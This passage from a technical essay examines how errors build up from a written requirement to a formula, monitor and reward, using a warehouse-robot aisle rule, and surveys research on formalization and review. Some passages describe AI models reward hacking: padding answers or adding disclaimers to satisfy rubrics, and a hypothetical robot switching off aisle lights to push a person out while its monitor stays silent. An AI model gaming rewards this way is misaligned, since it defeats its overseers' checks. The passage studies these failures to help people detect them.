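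About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. Another third went to answers that implied what the criterion required them to state, and the rest went to answers on roughly the right topic. The strong scorer made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. If a rubric for the warehouse robot had the criterion "stops when someone enters and stays still until the aisle is clear", a scorer that makes these mistakes would sometimes give credit to a robot that stopped but moved again before the aisle was clear.

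The weak scorer's own reward kept rising to the end of training, so it did not reveal the problem. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that costs less to run than three frontier judges. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped improving within 100 training steps of the peak in the judges' scores.

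A scorer that applies every criterion correctly still cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. With the strong medical scorer, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness dropped by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

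The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Longer answers meet more of the criteria that reward content, whether or not they are better. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy many of the safety items just by adding a standard disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained only one model per configuration. The judges are also language models, so they could share a bias toward short answers that patients lack, but this would not explain the drop in factual correctness.

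Other groups have seen similar problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that training reward and independently judged quality diverge under the standard method. It proposes omitting a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model cannot rely on a fixed template. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the scorer to study how models come to exploit them. Omitting criteria may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. For example, if a rubric lists only actions to take, a robot could stop, flash its lights and announce the delay, then drive on and still meet every criterion, unless the rubric also forbids moving while someone is in the aisle.

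## How errors combine along the chain and how to locate them

If the trained robot drives into an occupied aisle, the fault could lie in any step. The manager may have left something out, the translator may have written the wrong formula, the sensor data may be wrong, or the reward may undervalue waiting. The way errors from different steps interact affects how often the whole chain fails and where to look for the cause.

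### If the steps fail independently

In the simplest model, each step is faithful with a fixed probability, whatever happens at the other steps. The probability that the whole chain is faithful is then the product of the four. Suppose the steps are faithful 85%, 70%, 95% and 60% of the time. These values are assumptions, because the measured rates for any one step vary too much between tests to give a representative figure. If we treat the steps as a single sequence, the chain is faithful in

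0.85 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.34

of cases. The table follows 1,000 instructions through it.

| Step | Assumed share faithful | Still faithful afterwards | First error occurs here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent to requirement | 0.85 | 850 | 150 |
| Requirement to formula | 0.70 | 595 | 255 |
| Formula to monitor | 0.95 | 565 | 30 |
| Formula to reward | 0.60 | 339 | 226 |

The reward step fails most often, in 400 of the 1,000 cases, but 174 of those instructions had already gone wrong at an earlier step. An engineer who traced every failure back to its earliest error would therefore blame the formula step most often, for 255 instructions. Making that step perfect would save only about 145 of them, because the others would still go wrong at a later step.

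The chain actually splits after the formula, since the monitor and the reward are each derived from it. In 405 of the 1,000 cases, the formula no longer matches the intent, and the monitor and the reward both inherit the error. So even if every step fails independently, a team can't rely on the monitor to catch errors in the reward.

If we don't assume the steps fail independently, the same four values are consistent with anywhere from 10% to 60% of instructions coming through intact. The share is 10% if no instruction fails at more than one step, and 60% if every instruction that fails at another step also fails at the reward step.

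### 1,006 problems followed through three steps

No published study seems to have followed the same requirements through all four steps, so nobody knows where in that range a real chain lies. The closest substitute is a programming study, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten language models on 1,006 competition problems. For each problem, the models had to write a formal specification, a program in Rust, and a proof that the program meets the specification, first as separate tasks and then all three together.

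| Model | Specification | Program | Proof | Product | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 13.8% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 93.8% | 13.5% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.9% | 83.9% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps roughly predicts the success rate of the whole chain for the two strongest models here, but underestimates it for the weaker ones. Every model except GPT-5.5 did better than this product, which suggests that a model's successes at different steps cluster on the same problems.

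Differences in problem difficulty, as measured by the published ratings, explain little of why the combined result is higher than the product. Multiplying within each difficulty level and then averaging raises the prediction for Sonnet 4.6 from 2.2% to about 2.4%, still well short of the combined result of 3.5%. Another possible reason is that the separate proof task used the researchers' specification and program. In the combined task, a model proves things about its own program, which it may have written in a form that it finds easier to prove. The product and the combined result therefore don't measure quite the same abilities.

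### The strong-until error after the monitor

Multiplication also assumes that an error remains an error and matters equally at every later step. The strong aisle formula violates this assumption because its monitor is identical to the weak formula's.

Suppose a team runs that monitor in the warehouse for six months. It works well, and the engineers come to trust the formula, although the record would look the same if the formula used weak until. The team then trains a new robot on the formula, giving it a reward of 1 at the end of each shift that satisfies the formula.

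Someone is standing in the aisle. If the robot waits quietly, there is a 10% chance that the person leaves before the end of the shift. If the robot waits and sounds its horn, the chance is 60%, and the designer has set a penalty of 0.05 for the noise.

| Formula behind the reward | Wait quietly | Wait and sound the horn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak until | 1 | 0.95 |
| Strong until | 0.10 | 0.55 |

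The numbers are invented, but under the strong formula anything that makes the person more likely to leave raises the expected reward. A robot that controls the aisle lights might learn to switch them off. The monitor would not report a violation, because the robot stands still the whole time, as both formulas require. It would report one if the robot learned to drive at the person instead.

A later step can also repair the error by chance. If the engineer builds the reward from the monitor's states, it would fit the weak formula, which is the one the manager wanted. Or the engineer might read strong until as weak, as half the students did in one of Greenman and colleagues' surveys, and write a correct reward from an incorrect formula. The multiplication model would count two failures, although the robot behaves as intended. The repair is fragile because the next engineer may read the formula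 correctly and train a robot that sounds its horn at people.

Proofs can also hide errors. While building their benchmark, Xie and colleagues found 60 specifications that were too weak, although a proof had already shown that a correct program satisfied each one. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification also accepted −9 and −8. A correct program never returns these values, so the proof succeeded, and the researchers found the error only when they tried deliberately wrong outputs. For this reason, *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) counts a generated program as a success only if it passes both the proof and a separate check of the specification against the original requirement.

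### One model for several steps

Errors can also repeat. If the same language model writes the formula, derives the reward and then checks both, it may misunderstand "until" in the same way each time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

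P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If a translator is wrong 10% of the time, a checker misses an error 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both fail in 0.5% of cases. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text answers of different models, both fail in 2.1%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the checker fails only on cases that the translator also gets wrong.

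Correlation has the opposite effect on a chain in which every step must succeed. If two steps succeed 70% and 60% of the time, both succeed in 42% of cases when they are independent, but in 48% when their correlation is 0.25, because more of the failures fall on the same items. A team that uses one model for every step may therefore get more faithful results overall but find the remaining errors harder to detect.

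Using a checker from a different company seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models that judged whether fixed claims were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models judged simple claims, so the figures may not carry over to translations, where a checker has to compare two texts.

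Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. So as translators improve, checkers may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain. Using strong until may be one such error, since several benchmarks use it for sentences like the manager's.

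Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. An engineer could ask two checkers whether the aisle formula allows the robot to wait forever, and in a separate conversation whether it forbids this. But if both checkers read strong until as weak, they will consistently answer that the formula allows it, and the test will miss their shared error.

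### Translating back and forth

A method that names the faulty step would be more useful than one that only detects an error. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, built one that needs no reference formula:

1. A language model formalizes a rule.
2. It translates the formula back into English without seeing the rule.
3. It formalizes that English without seeing the original formula.
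4. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

If the formulas differ, a diagnosing model uses the rule, both formulas and the English in between to identify the earliest translation that changed the meaning. Its explanation may refer only to the texts immediately before and after that translation. The translating model then redoes that translation with the explanation as a hint, and any later translations run again. This happens up to three times.

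The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code into first-order logic, with a fixed vocabulary for each code and times written as numbers. The method could also work with LTL, because a solver can compare LTL formulas. The table gives the share of rules for which the two formulas agreed, and compares targeted repair with starting over up to three times.

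| Rules | Translator | Diagnosing model | Before repair | Start over | Repair the blamed step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 45% | 65% | 85% |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61% | 85% | 83% |
| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61% | 85% | 91% |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62% | 82% | 86% |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67% | 86% | 79% |
| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67% | 86% | 95% |

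Most of these results were stable when the researchers repeated the experiment, but Claude's small advantage over starting again on the wildlife rules disappeared.

The increases overstate how much the formulas improved. When Claude checked its own work, it traced the error to the final translation, from the English rendering to the second formula, in more than half of its diagnoses (55% for traffic and 60% for wildlife). Repairing that translation removed a false alarm but left the original formula, the one a team would use, unchanged.

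None of the repair methods worked for 26 of the rules. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring difficulties, each of which could arise in the warehouse:

- The vocabulary lacks a concept, so the two formalizations use different substitutes. For example, it might have a term for being in the aisle but none for entering it.
- The rule combines several conditions, and the formalizations group the "and" and "or" differently.
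- The rule has an exception. The English rendering turns it into a positive statement, and the second formalization then reverses its meaning. An "unless" for technicians with override badges could go wrong like this.
- A numerical limit depends on something else, and the translation drops the dependency. A robot might have two seconds to stop when empty and three when loaded, but end up with two seconds in every case.

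### Blaming a step

The choice of diagnosing model made a large difference. GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the original formalization in 83% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules. Redoing the formalization means redoing every later step, so most of these targeted repairs amounted to starting over. For the traffic rules, targeted repair took 14.6 model calls per repaired rule, compared with 10.5 for starting again without a diagnosis. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT did all the translating, the number of calls fell to 7.9 and agreement rose to 91%, the highest level for the traffic rules.

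Much of GPT's tendency to blame the original formalization came from its instructions, which were to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed this instruction and had GPT diagnose the same failures again, the share blamed on the original formalization fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. Because the failures were the same, the two sets of diagnoses disagreed on at least three quarters of them, so at least one set was wrong on more than a third. Counting a model's diagnoses is therefore an unreliable way to find which step loses the most meaning, even if the diagnoses help with repairs.

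Agreement between the formulas doesn't prove that either is right. The researchers had a smaller language model compare each original rule with its English rendering, and counted "drift" when the model judged them unrelated or contradictory. Across all the repair methods, drift occurred in about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29% of the others.

One cause could be a repeated error. If the original formalization drops a condition, the English rendering lacks it too, and the second formula will match the first. The strong aisle formula could pass in the same way. Its English rendering would probably say "until", and a model that tends to translate "until" as strong until would produce the same formula again.

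However, the 16% is not a count of wrong formulas, because the comparison covers the English rendering, which can be wrong even if the formula is right. The model that makes the comparison also tends to rely on shared words, which makes it unreliable for legal text.

A small human evaluation had more favourable results. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing whether they had passed the solver's test. One of the 14 that had passed was slightly wrong, as were three of the 11 that had failed, and none was badly wrong. This doesn't rule out a true error rate of 16% among passing formulas, because at that rate a sample of 14 would contain at most one error about a third of the time. The difference between the two groups could also easily be due to chance.

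Eight of the 11 formulas that failed the test were fine, so a failure is weak evidence against the original formula. The same researcher marked where each of the 11 had first lost meaning, and agreed with Claude on seven. That is better than guessing among three translations, but an engineer relying on Claude's answers would still look in the wrong place about a third of the time.

### Where bugs sit in verified systems

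Formally verified software shows where errors remain when one step is very reliable. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that coordinate several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof that its code met its specification. They found 16 bugs:

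- 11 in or around the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk
- 3 in the tools that ran the proofs
- 2 in specifications

A targeted search found no bugs in the proved coordination protocols. A sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs.

The connecting code resembles grounding, because it determines whether the proof's assumptions hold in the real world. One server relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived. The proof was still correct. Similarly, a correct monitor can be useless if "clear" comes from a slow sensor.

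Two of the tool bugs were much worse together than apart. Incompatible files made the proof checker crash, which by itself should only have produced an error message. But the software that read the checker's output stopped after the opening message, which listed no errors, and reported success. With both bugs present, the software would accept any program, including one that asserted something false.

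A correct program can hide a gap in its specification, as one of the specification bugs shows. The system discarded duplicate requests, as its users would expect, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn the feature off, and the proof still succeeded. The developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or the proof tool has a matching flaw that lets it through. This is probably why such failures are rare, but it also means that a flawed specification can go unnoticed while the code is correct.

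Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to give reliable proportions, but newer work has found a similar pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen acknowledges that parts of one library, libcrux, are not yet verified, and points out that the library's documentation lists what the proofs cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105 million automated tests of a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one bug in an unverified part that reads archive files and another in the software that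 runs all Lean programs.

Fonseca and colleagues turned their seven-line experiment into a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the proof still succeeds. Depending on the function, it needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to rediscover the missing requirement. Engineers could test the aisle rule similarly by making a simulated robot break it on purpose. If the robot drives off while a second worker is still in the aisle and the monitor reports nothing, either the formula or the grounding of "clear" has a gap. They can tell which by checking the recorded value of "clear" at that moment.

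## What reviewers catch in requirements, formulas and examples

Deliberate rule-breaking in a simulator can reveal a gap in the aisle rule, but a person still has to decide what the rule should say. That person can review the written requirement, the formula, or examples of what the robot does, and researchers have measured how well people review each. Most of the experiments are small, and they differ in time limits and kinds of error, so their results are only roughly comparable.

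In the experiments on requirements documents, researchers have a list of the faults, so they can count the ones reviewers miss. Most detection rates are far below the 87% at Bosch, where the total included only reported defects.

### Three ways to look for faults

In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili published a comparison of three reading methods, based on 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent, a telecommunications company. Reviewers worked in teams of three and used one of these methods:

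- Ad hoc: each reviewer gets a list of fault types, such as missing functions and ambiguous information, and searches in their own way.
- Checklist: each reviewer also gets detailed questions, for example about what happens when input arrives faster than the system can process it.
- Scenarios: each team member follows a different procedure. One looks for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

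A reviewer looking for missing functions in the warehouse requirements might list everything that can happen in an aisle and then check whether a sentence covers each event.

The teams read a 24-page specification of a water-level monitor, with 42 known faults, and a 31-page specification of a car's cruise control, with 26. These faults were in the original documents or were introduced accidentally during editing. Each reviewer read alone for up to two hours, and the team then met for up to two more to agree on a list. The table shows the average share of the known faults that teams included in their final lists.

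| Reviewers | Ad hoc or checklist | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 student teams | 35% | 51% |
| 6 professional teams | 21% | 38% |

The professionals' 38% comes from only four inspections, which ranged from 27% to 55%. Teams that started with scenarios also had to keep using them in the second round, so some of the difference could come from those teams being better to begin with. But the student data are more extensive and show a gap of about the same size.

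Surprisingly, the professionals found fewer faults than the students with every method. This may be because most of each document was in a formal tabular notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

Checklists, which Porter and Votta call the industry standard, did not help. Professional teams with a checklist found 16% of the faults on average, while those without one found about 25%.

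The team meetings did not help either. The professionals discovered 5.0% of the faults during meetings, but left out 6.7% that a member had found alone. For the students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reviewer out of reporting a fault, or that the reviewer may forget why it seemed wrong. If one person asks about a second worker in the aisle and the other two think the answer is obvious, the question could easily be left off the list.

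### Reading as a tester, a designer or a user

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues asked reviewers to work from the document as a tester, designer or user would, by designing tests, drafting a design or writing a manual. Reviewers who try to do this soon notice what the document leaves out.

The tester writes at least one test for each requirement and answers five questions along the way:

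1. Is there enough information to know what to test and what counts as passing?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test give the right value in the right units?
4. Could the person who builds the system read the requirement differently, and would that change the test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given what the reader knows about the application?

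For the aisle sentence, the first question exposes the missing stopping time, because a tester needs one to decide whether the robot passed. The fourth could reveal the two meanings of "clear". None of the five directly covers the case where the person never leaves, though a tester might think of it while inventing cases.

The reviewers were professional developers who worked on NASA flight software, 12 in a pilot in 1994 and 14 in a second run in 1995. They read documents in their usual way on the first day, then learned one perspective on the second day and applied it to different documents. Two documents described everyday systems, a cash machine with 29 planted defects and a parking garage with 27. The other two described flight software, with 15 planted defects each. In the pilot, readers had up to three hours per document, but only one reader took more than two.

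The readers did not meet. Basili and colleagues combined their lists afterwards to see what a team of three would have found.

| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, one perspective | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, three perspectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994, everyday systems | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, flight software | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
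| 1995, everyday systems | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, flight software | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

The teams' improvements were statistically significant for both kinds of document in 1995, but not in the pilot. Everyone used the new method second, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The biggest change in the table is for readers using their usual method rather than perspectives, whose detection rate for flight software rose from 14% to 47% between the two runs. Before the second run, the researchers shortened the flight documents, added training and moved the readers from their desks, where the telephone could interrupt them, to a classroom. The readers were also different people, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Still, a team that wants better reviews should probably start with shorter documents and a quiet room.

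The readers also found many of the same defects. If three readers each found a random 25% of the defects, they would find about 57% between them. With the usual method they found 48%, because some defects are easier for everyone to find. For readers using perspectives, the expected figure is 69% and the actual figure is 62%. The perspectives therefore reduced the overlap a little, but most of the team's improvement seems to come from each reader finding more.

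On the cash-machine document in 1995, six readers found 23 of the 29 defects between them. Only five of these were found from all three perspectives, and readers using each perspective found some that the others missed. The overlap was much greater on the flight documents, where several readers were tempted to go back to their usual method. Years of experience as a tester, designer or user made no clear difference to how much the readers found.

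A more structured review method does not always find more defects overall. Erlansson, Thelin and Höst (2002), in *Usage-Based Reading for Inspections of Software Requirements*, had 29 students review ten pages of requirements for a taxi system at home. Fourteen used a short checklist, and the other 15 worked through 24 descriptions of how people would use the system, starting with the most important. The students using the descriptions took longer and did not find more defects overall, perhaps because they had another ten pages to read and nobody had practised the method. They found more of the moderately serious defects, but most of them reported no minor ones.

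A review can also require a lot of sorting. In that study, the students' combined list had 89 entries. The researchers removed 11 duplicates and another 31 that were not real defects in the requirements, which left 47. Working projects also need someone to do this sorting, which the time limits in these experiments do not include.

### Nine teams and one document

Another approach is to keep the method and add reviewers. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) gave the same document to nine independent teams, a procedure called N-fold inspection. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* that the document described a railway control system and that each team had three students and six hours. One team found 35.1% of the planted faults on average, and all nine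 together found 77.8%.

If every team had found the same faults, the nine teams together would also have found 35%. If each team had had the same 35.1% chance of finding every fault, together they would have found 98%. The actual result lies between the two, so the teams found different faults, but some faults were hard for all of them to find.

Kantorowitz and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller experiments at the Technion. In one, seven student teams read a two-page document for a costume shop that contained 18 planted faults. Two faults were each listed by six teams, three by none, and most by fewer than half the teams. A second group of teams had 40 minutes instead of 20 and did no better, so lack of time did not explain the missed faults, at least for a document this short.

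A more likely explanation is that reviewers notice many faults only when they imagine a particular situation, and different reviewers imagine different situations. One reader of the aisle sentence might think of a second worker, while another might think of a floor sensor that has stopped sending data.

Kantorowitz and colleagues model the pattern by ordering the faults from easiest to hardest to find. A single team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest fault, and the chance falls linearly to zero as the faults get harder. For final-year students, it reaches zero about four fifths of the way down the list, and adding more teams doesn't find the rest. The average chance of finding a fault in the first four fifths is 45%, so one team finds 0.8 × 0.45 = 36% of all the faults on average.

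If one team finds a fault with probability p, the chance that at least one of j teams finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ʲ

For an easy fault with p = 0.9, a second team raises the chance of finding it from 90% to 99%, and further teams add almost nothing. For a hard fault with p = 0.1, going from one team to nine raises the chance from 10% to 61%. Averaged over all the faults, the model predicts that nine teams would find 71%. They found 77.8%, so the hardest faults are probably slightly easier to find than the straight line implies.

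Inexperienced reviewers found fewer faults, but adding teams helped there too. A single team of students with one year of study found 20% to 23% of the faults in the Technion documents, and seven or eight such teams together found about 60%.

These findings depend on planted faults resembling real ones. A researcher can delete a sentence about sensor failure and check which reviewers notice the gap, but can't deliberately omit a need that nobody has thought of yet. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well reviewers would find the kind of gap that Lutz and Mikulski saw in spacecraft already in flight.

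### Formulas that allow a loss

The reviewers in these experiments looked for faults in a document. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave people a formula and asked whether it was good enough. The 62 participants judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red players, who never moved. Each case showed a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), and had three possible answers:

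- valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- invalid: no plan can satisfy it
- invalid: some plan satisfies it but loses

Each person judged 30 of the 60 cases and earned more for correct answers. On average they got 45% right, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have got about 50%.

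Participants tended to err by judging specifications valid. They were right much more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong much more often than right about ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer could approve the strong aisle formula in the same way, by imagining a person who walks in, a robot that waits and a person who walks out. This run satisfies the formula but doesn't prompt the reviewer to consider a person who stays.

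Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some in English with each condition on its own indented line, and some as decision trees. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these formats, although participants preferred the English. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either.

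People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. The 13 most experienced were very confident, and were equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. A team therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which formulas to recheck.

### How far the game result carries over

Siu and colleagues do not claim that people would do equally badly with real robots. The game was new to everyone, whereas a warehouse manager knows the aisle and roughly how often things go wrong there. The participants also risked only a smaller payment. Even experts in formal methods had little relevant practice, because they rarely check specifications by hand this way.

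Other features made the task easier than real work. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The red players stood still, and the task had an objectively right answer, which the aisle sentence lacks.

The shortage of trained participants matters less when the question is whether the manager can approve a formula, because people without training are the right ones to test. But 13 volunteers are too few to conclude much about engineers who read formulas every week.

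The capture-the-flag players also had to consider every plan the formula allowed and compare it with a goal, which differs from checking a translation. This is closer to asking whether the aisle formula gives the manager what they want, a harder question that a faithful translation leaves open. A reviewer checking a translation has both the formula and the sentence in front of them, and the readers in Greenman and colleagues' surveys made mistakes in 15% to 24% of such answers.

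Researchers have rarely tested the claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but the authors. Siu's team suggests showing reviewers several specifications to choose from, or example runs alongside the formula.

### Approving and rejecting examples

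TiCoder, which asks users about the outputs of programs, relies on examples alone. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested it on 15 people, six from industry and nine from universities. (Lahiri describes them all as professional developers.)

TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. It runs every program on every test and counts how many programs pass and fail each one. A test's score is the smaller count divided by the larger. With five programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3, and a test that one passes and four fail scores 1/4. A test that all five pass scores 0, because the user's answer to it would not help choose between them. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test first, then discards the programs that contradict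 the user's answer.

In the experiment, GPT-3.5 supplied four faulty programs for each of three short tasks, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to say which program was right, if any. They did one task without tests. In another, they first approved or rejected two tests, and in the third, they saw only the inputs of two tests and supplied the outputs.

| What participants did first | Judged correctly | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
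| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approved or rejected two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied two outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% was not. Participants reported significantly lower mental load with both kinds of test, but the differences in time were not significant. Each condition had about 15 judgements, and 84% isn't a possible share of 15, so the percentages are probably estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

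The tests left three or four programs to choose from instead of five. This raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to at most 33%, so having fewer programs to read does not fully explain the result. The tests probably also showed people what to look for. Without them, several participants ran only the programs that looked right, or wrote tests that missed the bug.

Participants found it harder to supply an answer than to recognise one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer approved it. When Fakhoury and colleagues hid it, half the participants answered 3. If TiCoder had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. In another task, though, all the participants noticed that a proposed test was wrong about the text "Hello_world".

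After a mistaken answer, TiCoder discards every correct program. The researchers had also chosen tasks with tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs. A language model may not always write tests that good.

A larger trial replaced the user with software that always answered correctly. On one set of Python problems, the first choice of GPT-4-32k, an old model, was right 67% of the time without tests, 82% after one answer and only 84% after five.

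### Two runs for the manager

The same idea works for formulas, with runs of the robot in place of tests. Suppose the language models produce four candidate formulas for the aisle sentence. Each combines strong or weak until with one of two meanings of "clear", either that nobody is in the aisle or that the person who triggered the stop has left it. Two runs are enough to tell the four formulas apart.

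- Run A: someone walks in and never leaves. The robot stops and stays where it is.
- Run B: someone walks in, the robot stops, and a second person follows. The first person leaves, and the robot drives on while the second is still there.

| Candidate | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong until, nobody in the aisle | forbidden | forbidden |
| Weak until, nobody in the aisle | allowed | forbidden |
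| Strong until, first person has left | forbidden | allowed |
| Weak until, first person has left | allowed | allowed |

Each run splits the four candidates two against two, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. A run where the robot ignores the first person and drives on would score 0, because all four formulas forbid it. If the manager accepts run A and rejects run B, only the weak formula with an empty aisle is left, and the manager doesn't need to learn what "until" means in logic.

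Run A is hard to present because no video can show somebody never leaving. An engineer would have to ask in words whether the robot may keep waiting for as long as the person stays. The manager might reply that it may, but should call for help after ten minutes, which is more than a yes or no. TiCoder lets users mark a test as undefined, but that only records that the question did not fit. Somebody still has to add the new ten-minute limit to the requirement.

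A more serious weakness is that the method only checks runs on which the candidates disagree. All four formulas reject a run in which the robot takes half a second to stop, so that run also scores 0 and the manager never sees it. The review would therefore miss that the formulas allow no time for stopping. An engineer could avoid this by adding a few ordinary runs on which all the candidates agree and asking whether each verdict is right.

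Researchers are now building tools of this kind for temporal logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for learning a formula over finite runs from a person who only labels runs and answers questions in ordinary language. Examples also help people who can read the formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates example behaviour from an STL formula. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations. Neither paper gives a detection rate to compare with TiCoder's.

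### When a model wrote what people review

Many specifications now come from language models, and people seem to like them. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs rated SpecSyn's model-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones on a scale of one to five. But rating a specification is different from searching it for errors. Expert labels can miss flaws too, since Lahiri's automated checks found weak specifications that reviewers had labelled strong.

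People may still be better than models at finding the errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested whether language models could detect mistakes in model-written specifications for interactive planning tools. It concludes that people should identify the mistakes and the model should repair them. This fits Ma and colleagues' study, where engineers quickly corrected the faulty translations of spacecraft requirements, presumably once they knew which ones were wrong.

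A model's comments can also make reviewers less careful. In Guo and colleagues' study of linear algebra proofs, students who missed an unfaithful translation usually did so because the software had marked the step green. A talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) describes a more direct test, on people who review recorded exam sessions for cheating. The testers attached invented alerts to particular moments in sessions with no cheating, then mixed those sessions into the ordinary work. The reviewers scored above 90% on their usual accuracy measures, yet they accepted half of the invented alerts. The summary doesn't give the number of sessions, and a conference talk is weak evidence, but the result suggests that routine accuracy scores can miss a tendency to trust the software.

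Nobody seems to have run a similar test on people who review rubrics or recordings of trained robots, although the design would be easy to copy. A warehouse team could mix recordings of the robot moving while a second worker is in the aisle into a normal batch. Half of these recordings would carry a model-written note saying the aisle was clear, and the rest would have none. The difference in approvals would show how much the note influenced the reviewers.

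## Where an hour of review removes the most errors

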